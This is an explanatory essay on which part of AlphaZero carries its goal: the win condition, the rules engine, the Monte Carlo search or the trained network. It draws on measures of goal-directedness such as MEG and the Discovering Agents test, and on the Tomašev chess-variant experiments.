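# Which part of a search-based game agent carries its goal: the win condition, the rules engine, the search or the trained network

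## How a game program built on search works

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go at a superhuman level. The London company DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It started with only the rules of each game and learned the rest from games against itself. In the full paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (December 2018), Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

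Chess players were struck by how AlphaZero won. Players are usually reluctant to give up material, the combined value of their remaining pieces, but AlphaZero did so for a long-term advantage in several of its games against Stockfish. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's announcement of the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who saw a "very human sense of consistent purpose" in its play.

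When a chess player gives up a bishop for an attack that lands fifteen moves later, we explain the sacrifice by saying she wants to win. We can easily explain AlphaZero's sacrifices the same way, but it is less clear which part of the program carries that goal, because AlphaZero is made of separate pieces of software and none of them looks much like a desire.

### The four parts

Chess, shogi and Go are closed games, with fixed rules, a fixed list of legal moves in every position and a defined end. People could therefore write the win condition, the rules engine and the search procedure as ordinary code, and only the neural network comes from training.

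The win condition is a short coded test that scores a finished game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. It doesn't measure material or king safety, and checkmate on move 20 scores the same as checkmate on move 120. The programmers also had to settle some cases that human players rarely face, such as very long games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced AlphaZero in the preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They counted a chess or shogi game that ran past a maximum length as a draw, and scored an overlong game of Go under the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version of Go scoring that a computer can apply even where the players have not settled their borders.

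The rules engine is the exact simulator of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) list three jobs it does during a search: it produces the position that follows a move, supplies the legal moves, and detects the end of the game. (MuZero, the program they introduce, searches with a learned model instead.) They count the scoring of finished games as part of the same simulator, and it may well be implemented there. Scoring is still worth distinguishing from the rest of the engine, because a programmer could change what counts as winning without changing how any piece moves.

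The search procedure tries out lines of play inside the program and picks a move from the results. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a tree of positions joined by moves. For each move, it records how many times the search has tried it, the average score of the lines that went through it, and the probability that the network gave it. None of this is specific to chess, and DeepMind used the same search settings for all three games, apart from the amount of random exploration. The search is slow for a chess program. AlphaZero examines about 60,000 positions a second, against 60 million for Stockfish, so it matters a lot which positions it examines.

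The trained network guides that choice. In the notation of the AlphaZero papers, the network is a function (p, v) = f(s), where s is a position. For chess, the input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8, which record the current and preceding positions of the pieces, along with details such as castling rights and repetitions. The policy output p gives a probability for each of 4,672 possible moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero. The value output v is a single number that estimates the game's final score.

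That second output is the trained evaluator, which estimates the result of a game still in progress. It is easy to confuse with the win condition, which gives the actual result of a finished game, because both produce numbers from −1 to +1. The estimate can also take other forms. The *Alphazero Primer*, from the documentation of the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), describes a value output that splits the estimate into win, draw and loss.

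A network of this kind works for only one game. DeepMind trained separate networks for chess, shogi and Go, and the textbook chapter *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The chess and Go programs therefore differ in their rules engines, their scoring of finished games and the contents of their networks, but their search procedure is practically the same.

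### One move from start to finish

The 2018 paper traces AlphaZero's search for a single move in the first of its published games against Stockfish. AlphaZero is playing White, and Stockfish has just moved its queen to f8. White has two pawn moves of interest, to c6 and to d5.

The search starts from the position on the board and makes many passes, each down a single line of play. At every step the search picks a move to try, using a formula that favours moves with a good average so far, a high probability from the policy output and few earlier visits. The rules engine then returns the resulting position. When it is Black's turn in the imagined line, the search picks Black's move with the same formula and the same network, so in effect it models its opponent as another copy of AlphaZero, whoever the real opponent is. The pass ends at the leaf, the first position it reaches that the search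 has not examined before.

If the game is over at the leaf, the win condition scores it. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that AlphaZero uses the simulator's value for these terminal positions, not the network's. If the game is still going on, the program runs the network once on the leaf. The trained evaluator supplies the score, and the policy output supplies the probabilities that steer later passes beyond this point.

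Older programs with this kind of search scored each leaf by playing the game out to the end with quick, rough moves, so every pass used the win condition. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor, dropped these playouts and relied on the network alone to score leaves, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaZero does the same. This change matters a good deal for where the goal sits, because most of the scoring during play now comes from a learned estimate instead of a coded test.

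The search then passes the score back up the line. Each move along the way has its visit count raised by one and the new score added to its average, with the sign reversed for the other player because whatever is good for White is bad for Black. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the search has tried the pawn move to d5 three times and found leaves worth 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2 to White, for an average of 0.2. If a fourth pass ends with White checkmated, the score is −1 and the average drops to −0.1. The move may still be good, because White may have gone wrong further down the line. In that case, later passes will tend to avoid the mistake and the average will recover.

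Stockfish's search instead assumes the best reply at every turn and carries a single score back to the current position, so one badly misjudged position can decide that score. Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network's errors tend to cancel out when evaluations are averaged, as they are in AlphaZero's search, and that this may be why the two combine so well.

After the last pass, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. In the example, it considers the pawn move to c6 but eventually plays the pawn to d5. The paper shows the tree at stages from a hundred passes to a million. Visits are a safer guide than the average because a high average may come from only a few lines. A move gets a large share of the visits only if its average stays high as the search keeps trying it.

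The program does not add up material at any point in this sequence. The 2016 version of Stockfish did, and its evaluation included point values for the pieces that people and automatic tuning had set. AlphaZero sacrifices a piece when the lines with the sacrifice keep scoring better than the lines without it. Most of those scores come from the trained evaluator.

### Training by self-play

The network starts with random parameters, so its first suggestions and estimates are worthless. The program plays against itself, using the current network and the full search to choose moves for both sides. In these training games it makes 800 passes for each move and plays less strictly than in a match. It draws each move at random in proportion to the visit counts, so a move with 60 per cent of the visits is played 60 per cent of the time. It also adds noise to the probabilities at the top of the tree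 so that unlikely moves are sometimes tried.

When the game ends, the win condition scores it. The program now has a record of every position in the game with two labels attached. One is the final result, z, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. The other is the set of visit shares, π, that the search produced in that position. Training adjusts the network's parameters, written θ, to make this quantity smaller:

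l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result and the value output. If the value output for a position was 0.2 and the player to move went on to win (a result of 1), the gap is 0.8, and training raises the estimate for that position. The middle term shrinks as the policy output comes to match the visit shares, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing too large.

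A game's final result is a crude label for any one position in it, because every position in a won game counts as a win for the winner, even one where the winner blundered and the opponent didn't notice. But similar positions occur in many games with different results, and the estimate that minimises the squared error over them is their average result. A network trained only on final results can therefore produce sensible estimates for the middle of a game.

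The policy output is trained to imitate the search, using the visit counts as its targets rather than the final result. This helps because, according to Silver and colleagues, the search usually selects much stronger moves than the network would by itself. Training copies part of that improvement into the network, the next search starts from better suggestions, and the loop repeats. *AlphaZero*, OpenSpiel's notes on its independent re-implementation, describes the same loop, in which a search that uses the network also generates the network's training data. For chess, DeepMind ran the loop for 44 million games in about nine hours, on some 5,000 specialised chips.

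### Where the win condition enters

The program therefore uses the win condition both during play, to score any terminal positions the search reaches, and during training, to produce the labels the evaluator learns from.

The win condition affects play and training differently. During play, it gives exact scores, but only for finished games. In the opening, with dozens of moves still to come, a search may reach no finished game, and then every score in the tree is the evaluator's estimate. Close to checkmate, exact scores start to dominate. In training, the win condition affects the whole game, since the final result labels every position that led to it. It also affects training through the search, which training games use too. Terminal scores in those searches shift the visit counts, and the policy output learns from the visit counts. A programmer who wanted to change the win condition would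 have to decide whether to change it in play, in training or in both.

AlphaGo Zero also used wins to choose between whole networks. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and only if it won more than 55 per cent did it take over generating the training games. AlphaZero has no such contest and continually updates a single network.

The evaluator also had a small influence on its own training labels. To save time, AlphaGo Zero resigned training games that it estimated were clearly lost, so the labels for those games came from the evaluator's judgement rather than from a finished board. It played a tenth of the games to the end regardless, and these were used to keep the share of wrongly resigned games below 5 per cent.

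| Part | Origin | Role in play | Role in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win condition | Written by people | Scores terminal positions in the search | The same, and labels each finished game |
| Rules engine | Written by people | Supplies legal moves, next positions and the end of the game | The same, in self-play games |
| Search procedure | Written by people | Picks the move | Picks the moves and supplies targets for the policy output |
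| Trained network: policy output | Learned | Suggests moves to the search | The same, while it learns from visit counts |
| Trained network: value output | Learned | Scores leaves where the game is not over | The same, while it learns from results |
| Updating of the network's parameters | Written by people | None | Fits the network to its labels |

A language-model agent is a different sort of program, built around a neural network that learned to predict text from a very large body of writing and usually had further training to follow instructions. The model itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when another program runs it in a loop and turns its outputs into actions. Each time, the program gives the model its instructions, a record of what has happened so far and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use one of the tools,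 and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the record. An agent asked to repair a piece of software might read the code, edit a file, run the tests, find that one still fails and edit the file again.

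## What it means to say that a part of a program carries a goal

When someone asks a language-model agent to repair a piece of software, the request states the agent's goal in words. AlphaZero's programmers stated its goal in code when they wrote the win condition. Both texts contain the goal in a sense, but a text can contain a goal without trying to achieve it, as a chess rulebook contains the goal of chess without trying to win.

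### Four meanings of having a goal

Having a goal can mean stating it, representing it, scoring outcomes by it, or choosing actions because of it. At a chess tournament, these roles are separate. The rulebook states that checkmate wins. A commentator who keeps estimating White's chances represents winning, because something in her head stands for it and changes with the game. The arbiter scores the finished game. The players choose moves because of where the moves lead, and they are the ones we would describe as trying to win.

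AlphaZero divides these jobs too, though less neatly. The win condition states the goal and scores finished games by it. The trained evaluator does the commentator's job by representing the likely result of a game in progress. It also does some of the arbiter's job, because the search uses its estimates as scores. The search procedure picks the move. If scoring finished games counts as the win condition's job, the rules engine does none of the four.

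A program can also behave as if it had an aim that no part of it states or represents. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported a chess programmer's complaint that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. This described the program's play well, and an opponent could have used it, but nothing in the code stood for that rule, and the habit was a by-product of other things the program did.

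Goal-directedness is the degree to which we can explain a system's choices by the outcome they serve, so it is mainly about choosing. Stating, representing and scoring matter when the choices depend on them. If no other part of AlphaZero consulted the win condition, the win condition would still state the goal of chess, but it would not affect how AlphaZero plays.

Researchers have three main ways to decide whether a system is goal-directed. They can check how well assuming it has a goal predicts its behavior, change its circumstances and see whether it adapts, or look inside it to see how it picks its actions.

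### Attributing a goal by prediction

Dennett's main example in "Intentional Systems" (1971) was a chess computer. You could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits, or from its design, by working through the program step by step. You could also take what he called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer wants to win and knows the rules and the position, then predicting that it will make the most sensible move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, so a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine as a rational player. If such predictions work, the computer is an intentional system in his sense, even if it contains nothing that resembles a desire.

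The intentional stance suits AlphaZero quite well. Nobody could predict its pawn move to d5 by doing the network's arithmetic by hand, but a strong player who assumes that AlphaZero wants to win has a fair chance of predicting it. However, the stance has no threshold for how much better than guesswork the predictions must be before we should take the goal seriously.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under this measure, the better we can predict a decision by assuming that it optimises a utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a number), the more goal-directed the decision is with respect to that function.

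To calculate this, they need a model of how something with the goal would behave. Perfect play would be too strict a standard, since a weak player may want to win as well. So they build a family of models that covers every level of success, and make each one as random as its level of success allows. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) For a single choice, each model gives a move this probability:

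p(move) = exp(β × U(move)) / Σ exp(β × U)

Here U is the expected utility of a move, the sum runs over all the available moves, and β sets the level of skill. At β = 0 the model plays at random, and as β grows it picks the best move more and more reliably. The score compares the model's predictions with random guessing among n moves:

MEG = average of [log p(move played) − log(1/n)]

The measure uses whichever β makes this largest. Suppose a player repeatedly chooses between two moves, one that wins (U = 1) and one that loses (U = −1), and picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model has β of about 1.1 and gives the better move a probability of 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, its average log-probability is 0.9 × log 0.9 + 0.1 × log 0.1, or about −0.47. Random guessing scores −1, so the difference is 0.53 bits. For a player who moves at random, the difference would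 be 0.

| How often the player picks the better of two moves | Best-fitting β | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 0.53 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 10% | −1.10 | 0.53 |

In the last row, a player who nearly always picks the losing move scores as high as one who nearly always picks the winning move, because the same utility function predicts both equally well once β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they are measuring how unlikely it is that the player's results are an accident. They also suggest making the score negative for any player who does worse than random, which is necessary for telling whether a chess program is trying to win or to lose.

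The maximum score grows with the number of options. A chess position with 30 legal moves allows up to about 4.9 bits for one move, and the bits add up over a game, so a long game can supply far more evidence of a goal than a single move. Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence, so beating a beginner at chess tells us less than beating Stockfish. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the MEG of the best possible strategy in a small grid world where the wind sometimes blows the player towards a cliff. The score was 37.8 (in natural logarithms) with a target of one square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. They read the overall fall as a sign that success at an easier task is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation.

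The experimenters then had the calculation search for the best-fitting utility function. The resulting score stayed between about 32 and 35 regardless of the target's size. The best strategy always headed for the nearest target squares, so it looked strongly directed at those squares in particular. The best-fitting utility function therefore described a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had set.

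A single part of AlphaZero, the policy output, could score well. If you let it play its most probable legal move without search, it becomes a player, and its moves have a MEG with respect to winning. The trained evaluator is harder to measure because it makes no moves. You could add a rule, such as "play the move that leads to the position with the best estimate", but then you are measuring the network and the rule together. You could instead count the number it produces as its action. MacDermott and colleagues warn against this kind of approach because, with a flexible enough choice of utility functions, every deterministic system is maximally goal-directed with respect to its own outputs. The evaluator would then have the goal of producing exactly the numbers it produces, which is true but uninformative.

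One of their theorems raises a difficulty for the whole program as well. If a decision affects an outcome only through something intermediate, the decision is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the outcome. A chess move affects the result only through the position it produces. So some ranking of the next positions must predict AlphaZero's moves at least as well as "it wants to win" does, and the trained evaluator supplies a ranking of positions. Prediction alone can't settle whether the program picks moves to win or to reach positions that its evaluator rates highly.

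MEG also depends only on situations that actually come up. A program that aims to win and a program that aims to keep its pieces may play the same moves in nearly every game we record. To tell them apart, someone has to create a situation where the two aims call for different moves.

### Attributing a goal by intervention

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of an agent on such changes. It proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, its way of choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

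The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time. If the cheese is instead on the right only 10 per cent of the time, trying to go right works just 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that wants cheese will switch to the left once it has had enough trials to learn of the change. This switch is the evidence that the cheese was the reason for its choice.

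The same method can separate what a system pursues as an end from what it pursues as a means. The mouse also adapts to changes in the ice, which might mean that it cares about its position. To test this, the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. A chess version would cut the link between material and the result of the game. A program that kept collecting pieces after they stopped helping it win would be treating material as an end in itself.

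Whether a system counts as an agent depends heavily on whether it may be rebuilt or retrained. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat whose heater has been altered so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so by their definition it is not an agent. But designers who knew about the altered heater would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, they say that when a program is trained by reward, the finished policy is generally not an agent, because it no longer changes, but the training process that produced it is. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

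They do not discuss programs that search, but their definition is easy to apply to them. Suppose the programmers reverse AlphaZero's win condition, so that a player who gives checkmate loses. The policy output alone would keep favoring the same moves. You could tell a human player that the rules were reversed, but the network's input describes the board and its history and has no way to indicate the change. The frozen network on its own is therefore not an agent. If the program may retrain, it will play new games and learn from the reversed results, so it counts as an agent.

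The full program with its search running and its network frozen falls somewhere in between. Near the end of a game, where the search reaches finished games, a changed win condition can alter the program's choices without any training. Earlier in the game, those choices depend on estimates that the network learned under the old scoring. Experiments can measure how far the program's play follows the changed win condition, but a yes-or-no definition is hard to apply to this case. MacDermott and colleagues criticize *Discovering Agents* on similar grounds and prefer a measure that comes in degrees.

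Because AlphaZero's parts are separate, we can also use a more targeted version of the method, the intervention test, in which we change one part, hold the others fixed, and see whether the program's choices now serve a different outcome. If they do, the goal depended on that part. This doesn't show that the part has a goal of its own. For example, a driver given the wrong address will drive to the wrong house, although the address itself has no goal.

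Kenton and colleagues come closest to the question of parts in their analysis of actor-critic systems, a common design for learning from reward. The critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and the actor uses those estimates to pick an action. When Kenton and colleagues model the two parts separately, they find two agents with different aims. The actor aims for a high estimate from the critic. The critic aims for accuracy, because its training minimises the squared gap between its estimate and the actual reward. When they model the two parts as one system, they find a single agent that aims for reward.

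AlphaZero looks a lot like this. Like the critic, its evaluator learns by minimising a squared gap, and its search favours moves that lead to high estimates. By analogy, the evaluator aims to be accurate, the search aims for high scores, and only the two together aim to win. The analogy is imperfect because AlphaZero's search also uses exact scores from finished games. The critic also counts as an agent only while it can learn. After training, AlphaZero's evaluator is frozen, so it fails the test for the same reason as the policy output.

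The actor-critic case also shows how an analysis of parts can go wrong. Kenton and colleagues describe a seemingly reasonable model, raised with them by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which only the critic appears as an agent. The critic's only goal is accuracy, so under a standard analysis of that model, nothing in the system is trying to influence the reward. That is false of the system as a whole, which picks its actions to get reward. It would be the same mistake to examine AlphaZero's evaluator by itself, find that it aims only at accuracy, and conclude that the program doesn't try to win.

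There is no neutral way to choose the boundaries. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what their method labels as a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If the model includes the final position but not the result of the game, the method will label the final position as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method requires someone to mark certain variables in advance as "mechanisms", such as the rule that sets where the cheese is, and that two versions of essentially the same model can produce different results depending on those marks.

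### Attributing a goal by mechanism

Prediction and intervention both rely on a system's behaviour. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Adam Shimi disagreed in an online exchange about whether goal-directedness should depend only on behaviour. Shimi held that it should, because the properties people want to predict from it, such as safety, depend only on behaviour. Ngo replied with the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program and an ancestor of AlphaZero. The full program searches through a range of possible games and picks moves that do well in many of them. Its value network, which estimates who is winning, is still very good at Go without the search, but does not itself search through many games. Ngo thought it would be hard to tell from behaviour that the two were thinking differently, but that knowing this would still help a lot in predicting their moves in positions nobody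 had seen them play.

An observer would probably notice that the full program plays better. But a gap in strength is not evidence of search in particular, since a larger network might also play better than a smaller one. Ngo's point about unfamiliar positions seems right, since a program that searches can find a consequence that its network never learned about. (A network might also learn to look ahead internally, and researchers have searched for signs of this in chess networks.)

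Shimi partly conceded the point. He argued that if we knew how a system would behave in every possible situation, we would learn nothing more about what it would do by looking inside it. But nobody can know this, and he agreed that looking inside is the only practical way to get the information. In a follow-up post, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, he maintained that what people care about in goal-directedness is a range of possible behaviours. Another participant in the earlier discussion had objected that this view reverses cause and effect. The participant argued that a system behaves as it does because it is goal-directed, so the fact that safety depends on behaviour does not make goal-directedness a matter of behaviour.

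*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* draws a comparison with automata, which are simple abstract machines that read symbols and move from state to state. Some automata always have exactly one next state, and others may have several. You can build a machine of the first kind that emulates one of the second, and it is then correct to classify it as the first kind by its mechanism and as the second kind by its behaviour. A network that plays as if it were searching could be a similar case.

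The mechanistic approach has the advantage that it can describe AlphaZero's evaluator as taking in a position and putting out an estimate, without pretending that it makes moves. But there is no agreed account of which mechanisms amount to having a goal, so knowing exactly how the program works doesn't settle which part has one. The search comes closest if a goal requires comparing possible futures and picking one, while the evaluator does if a goal requires an internal quantity that stands for success.

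Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to avoid the problem by learning from examples. They generated 10,000 small artificial worlds, worked out the best policy for a reward in half of them, and used random policies in the other half. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was how often a policy chose actions that left it where it was, which was less often for the reward-seeking policies. They also applied the idea to the internal activity of language models. Such a classifier can recognise the kind of training that tends to produce goal-directed policies, but it doesn't identify the goal or the part of the system that makes the choices depend on it.

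### Whether goal-directedness can be measured at all

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of this can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score such as MEG describes how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it, not a property of the system itself.

Some of their objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so we again can't learn from its choices whether it wants cheese. The same problem arises in chess when only one move is legal. But these cases barely weaken MEG if we read it as MacDermott and colleagues do, as a measure of evidence. They say that a lack of evidence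 for a goal need not mean that the goal is absent. A forced move scores zero, so we should look at other moves.

The problem of granularity is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that there is a general way to separate a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. The grid-world experiment supports this doubt, because the best-fitting goal there was narrower than the real one.

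At least in a closed game, we can distinguish some candidate goals by the choices a program makes. Suppose it must choose between a certain draw and a risky line that wins 40 per cent of the time and loses 60 per cent. Under the usual scoring of +1, 0 and −1, the risky line is worth −0.2, so the draw is better. A program that maximised only its number of wins would take the risk. If the chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, the risky line becomes better under the usual scoring too, but a program that minimised only its number of losses would still take the draw. Tests like these can rule out some rival goals, but not every conceivable one.

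MEG treats a single decision-maker in an environment that doesn't reason about it. In MacDermott and colleagues' example of two mice competing for the cheese, each mouse's best choice depends on the other's, and the calculations can quickly become unmanageable. The same difficulty seems to apply to chess, where a program always has an opponent. An experimenter can avoid part of it by holding the opponent fixed, so that the opponent becomes part of the environment. Less is also hidden in chess than in the mouse example, because both players see the whole board. The size of the calculation remains an obstacle. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be intractable in large problems, and they tested it only on small grids.

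Rajcic and Søgaard argue against the mechanistic approach on the grounds that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so there may be no common trace to find. As an illustration, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifier did no better than chance, though they concede that the fault may lie with the classifier. The experiment is also narrow, since a task that can't be read from raw weights might still be readable from the network's activity while it runs. For AlphaZero, the objection applies only to the trained network, because people wrote the win condition, the rules engine and the search procedure, and anyone with the code can read what those parts do.

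The objection that these measures are relative to a model is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. Speed is also relative to a frame of reference, yet two people who use the same frame will measure the same speed. Similarly, MEG has a definite value once researchers have fixed the decisions, the possible outcomes and the utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful if their users state the assumptions. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* goes further and proposes intervention-based tests to distinguish a mechanism that stores information about a goal from the mere appearance of one. For AlphaZero, the most important assumption to state is the boundary of the system being measured, because the results can differ between the evaluator, the search and the whole program.

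They also argue that something outside a system can help determine its goal, which makes it harder to locate the goal inside a single part. A mouse might learn to look for something yellow and still be searching for cheese, because the yellow things in its world are cheese. Similarly, the trained evaluator's output estimates the result of a chess game only because training fitted it to the results of chess games. If the programmers had trained the same network on reversed results, an output of 0.9 would forecast defeat under the ordinary rules. To know what the output estimates, we therefore need to know the win condition used to label the training games.

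## Whether the rules engine carries the goal

The rules engine is a more serious candidate for carrying the goal than a list of rules might seem to be.

### The case for the engine

AlphaZero can't look ahead without the rules engine. The search can select the pawn move to d5, but only the engine can produce the resulting position and the positions after each of Black's replies. If having a goal means choosing moves because of where they lead, the engine holds the program's only exact information about that.

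Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its actions had different effects, which adds to the case for the engine. A change in the rules doesn't alter the frozen network, but it can reach the search through the engine. If a programmer edits the engine so that pawns can also step sideways, the search will receive positions in which a pawn has done so, and the program may play the move if those lines score well. The program will then have adapted, through the engine, to a change in the effects of its actions.

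The engine's code usually also contains the test for a finished game, because that test can depend on the legal moves. Checkmate means that a player's king is under attack and the player has no legal move, so a program has to work out the legal moves to detect it. Changing how the pieces move can therefore change which positions are won. For example, a knight can mate a king that is hemmed in by its own pieces. If players could capture their own pieces, many of these positions would no longer be checkmate, because the king could escape by taking one of the pieces around it.

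### One engine for two players

Both players use the same rules engine, which is a problem for the view that the engine carries the goal. When the search simulates a move for White or a reply for Black, the engine determines what is possible and returns the next position, but it leaves open which move either player prefers. The players' aims are opposed, since a win for one is a loss for the other. If the engine carried White's aim, it would have to carry Black's too, and then it couldn't explain why White prefers one move to another.

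The same rules engine could serve a program that tries to win, one that tries to lose, or one that solves helpmates, which are chess puzzles in which White and Black cooperate to get Black's king mated. It would return the same positions in every case, so it doesn't carry even the aim that both players share, that whoever is to move should win. The programs would differ in how they score finished games and in what their search does with the scores.

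The argument from foresight has a similar weakness. A driver with a new map may take a different road to the same house. If AlphaZero starts to use sideways pawn moves, this suggests that its moves serve some goal, but not that the goal is in the part that supplied the new moves. (A program that gets its foresight ready-made may be less of an agent for it, but that is a separate question.)

The rules and the win condition are separate even when they share a module, since a programmer can edit the line that scores a finished game without touching the moves. Chess has changed in both its moves and its scoring. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, point out that the queen and bishop had much more restricted moves in Shatranj, an early form of the game. Stalemate, in which the player to move has no legal move but is not in check, counted as a win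 in Shatranj and is now a draw.

### Changing the rules and changing the score

Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero to test nine variants of chess. Eight change the legal moves. The ninth, Stalemate=win, keeps the legal moves the same but gives the win to a player who forces stalemate. For each variant, they trained a new AlphaZero from scratch with the same settings and the usual scores of +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Each program then played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move.

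| Game | What changed | Games that used the new move | Draws in the 10,000 fast games | Value of a queen in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Nothing | – | 8,820 | 9.5 |
| Stalemate=win | The score for stalemate | – | 8,606 | 8.96 |
| No-castling | Players may not castle | – | 8,441 | 9.49 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 52.5% | 8,783 | 9.42 |
| Torpedo | Pawns may advance two squares from anywhere | 94% | 7,191 | 7.12 |
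| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step back | 96.3% | 9,160 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 99.6% | 8,815 | 5.92 |

Play changed a great deal. In Pawn-sideways chess, 11.4 per cent of all moves were sideways pawn moves. Tomašev and colleagues estimated the value of each piece by fitting a simple formula that predicts a game's result from how many more of each kind of piece one side has than the other. For classical chess, the formula gave values close to those in chess books. With sideways pawns, the queen's value fell from 9.5 pawns to 5.92 and the knight's from 3.05 to 1.8, because the pawns had become much stronger.

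These values come from the results of games, so they measure what helps to win in each variant, which might differ from what the program prefers. But AlphaZero's choices changed in the same direction. In Pawn-sideways chess, it frequently exchanged a knight or bishop for two pawns, usually a poor trade in classical chess. This comparison is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose for separating ends from means. A program that valued knights for their own sake would have no reason to value them less when pawns became more mobile.

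Stalemate=win keeps the legal moves of classical chess but scores stalemate as a win instead of a draw, and AlphaZero's choices changed to suit the new scoring. It won 37.2 per cent of its decisive games by stalemate, which is about 520 wins by the counts that Tomašev and colleagues give for the fast games. The variant produced only about 210 more decisive games than classical chess did, so many of the stalemates must have replaced checkmates. Tomašev and colleagues did find that AlphaZero often chose stalemate when both were possible. Under classical scoring, each of those choices would have turned a won game into a draw.

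In Self-capture chess, for example, about 1 per cent of the self-captures took the player's own queen, mostly in positions that were already won. Tomašev and colleagues explain that AlphaZero had no incentive to win quickly. The score therefore did not penalise these captures, which the new rule had made possible.

Letting pawns move sideways altered play far more than counting stalemate as a win, but it left the goal unchanged. Kramnik judged that the stalemate change had little effect on the opening and middlegame, while he found some of the patterns in Pawn-sideways chess "alien" to a classical player. Tomašev and colleagues also measured how much less probable classical openings, up to ten moves by each side, become under a network trained on another variant. The average gap, in natural logarithms, was 2.59 for Stalemate=win and 24.23 for Pawn-sideways. This makes a typical classical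 opening about 13 times less probable in the first case and about 30 billion times less probable in the second. (Two networks trained separately on classical chess would probably differ somewhat too.) The intervention test depends on which outcome the new moves serve, not on how much play changes, and with sideways pawns the moves still served checkmate.

The study is indirect evidence for this, because it was designed to find good games for people and did not measure goal-directedness. The aim of winning stayed the same partly because the experimenters kept it in the training labels. The programs played only against themselves, and there were no other strong players of these variants to compare them with, so Tomašev and colleagues relied on Kramnik to judge the quality of play.

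They also retrained the network each time, so two parts of the program changed at once. A stricter test would change the engine and keep the network frozen. Some of the frozen network's suggestions would then be outdated. In a variant where pawns can only move one square, for example, the retrained network gave 60 per cent of its probability to four modest first moves, while the network trained on classical chess gave them 13 per cent. With a frozen network, the program would probably play the new game less well, but there is no reason to expect it to play for anything other than checkmate.

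### MuZero's substitute for the engine

People wrote AlphaZero's rules engine, but a language model can write one too, and a neural network can learn to stand in for one. MuZero takes the last of these routes, and its search uses no coded engine beyond the first move. Schrittwieser and colleagues built its learned model from three functions:

s⁰ = h(record of the board)

r, s′ = g(s, a)

p, v = f(s)

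The representation function h turns the record of the board into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state s and a move a, and gives the next hidden state s′ and any immediate reward r. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a policy and a value, much as AlphaZero's network does for a position. To look three moves ahead, the program applies h once and g three times.

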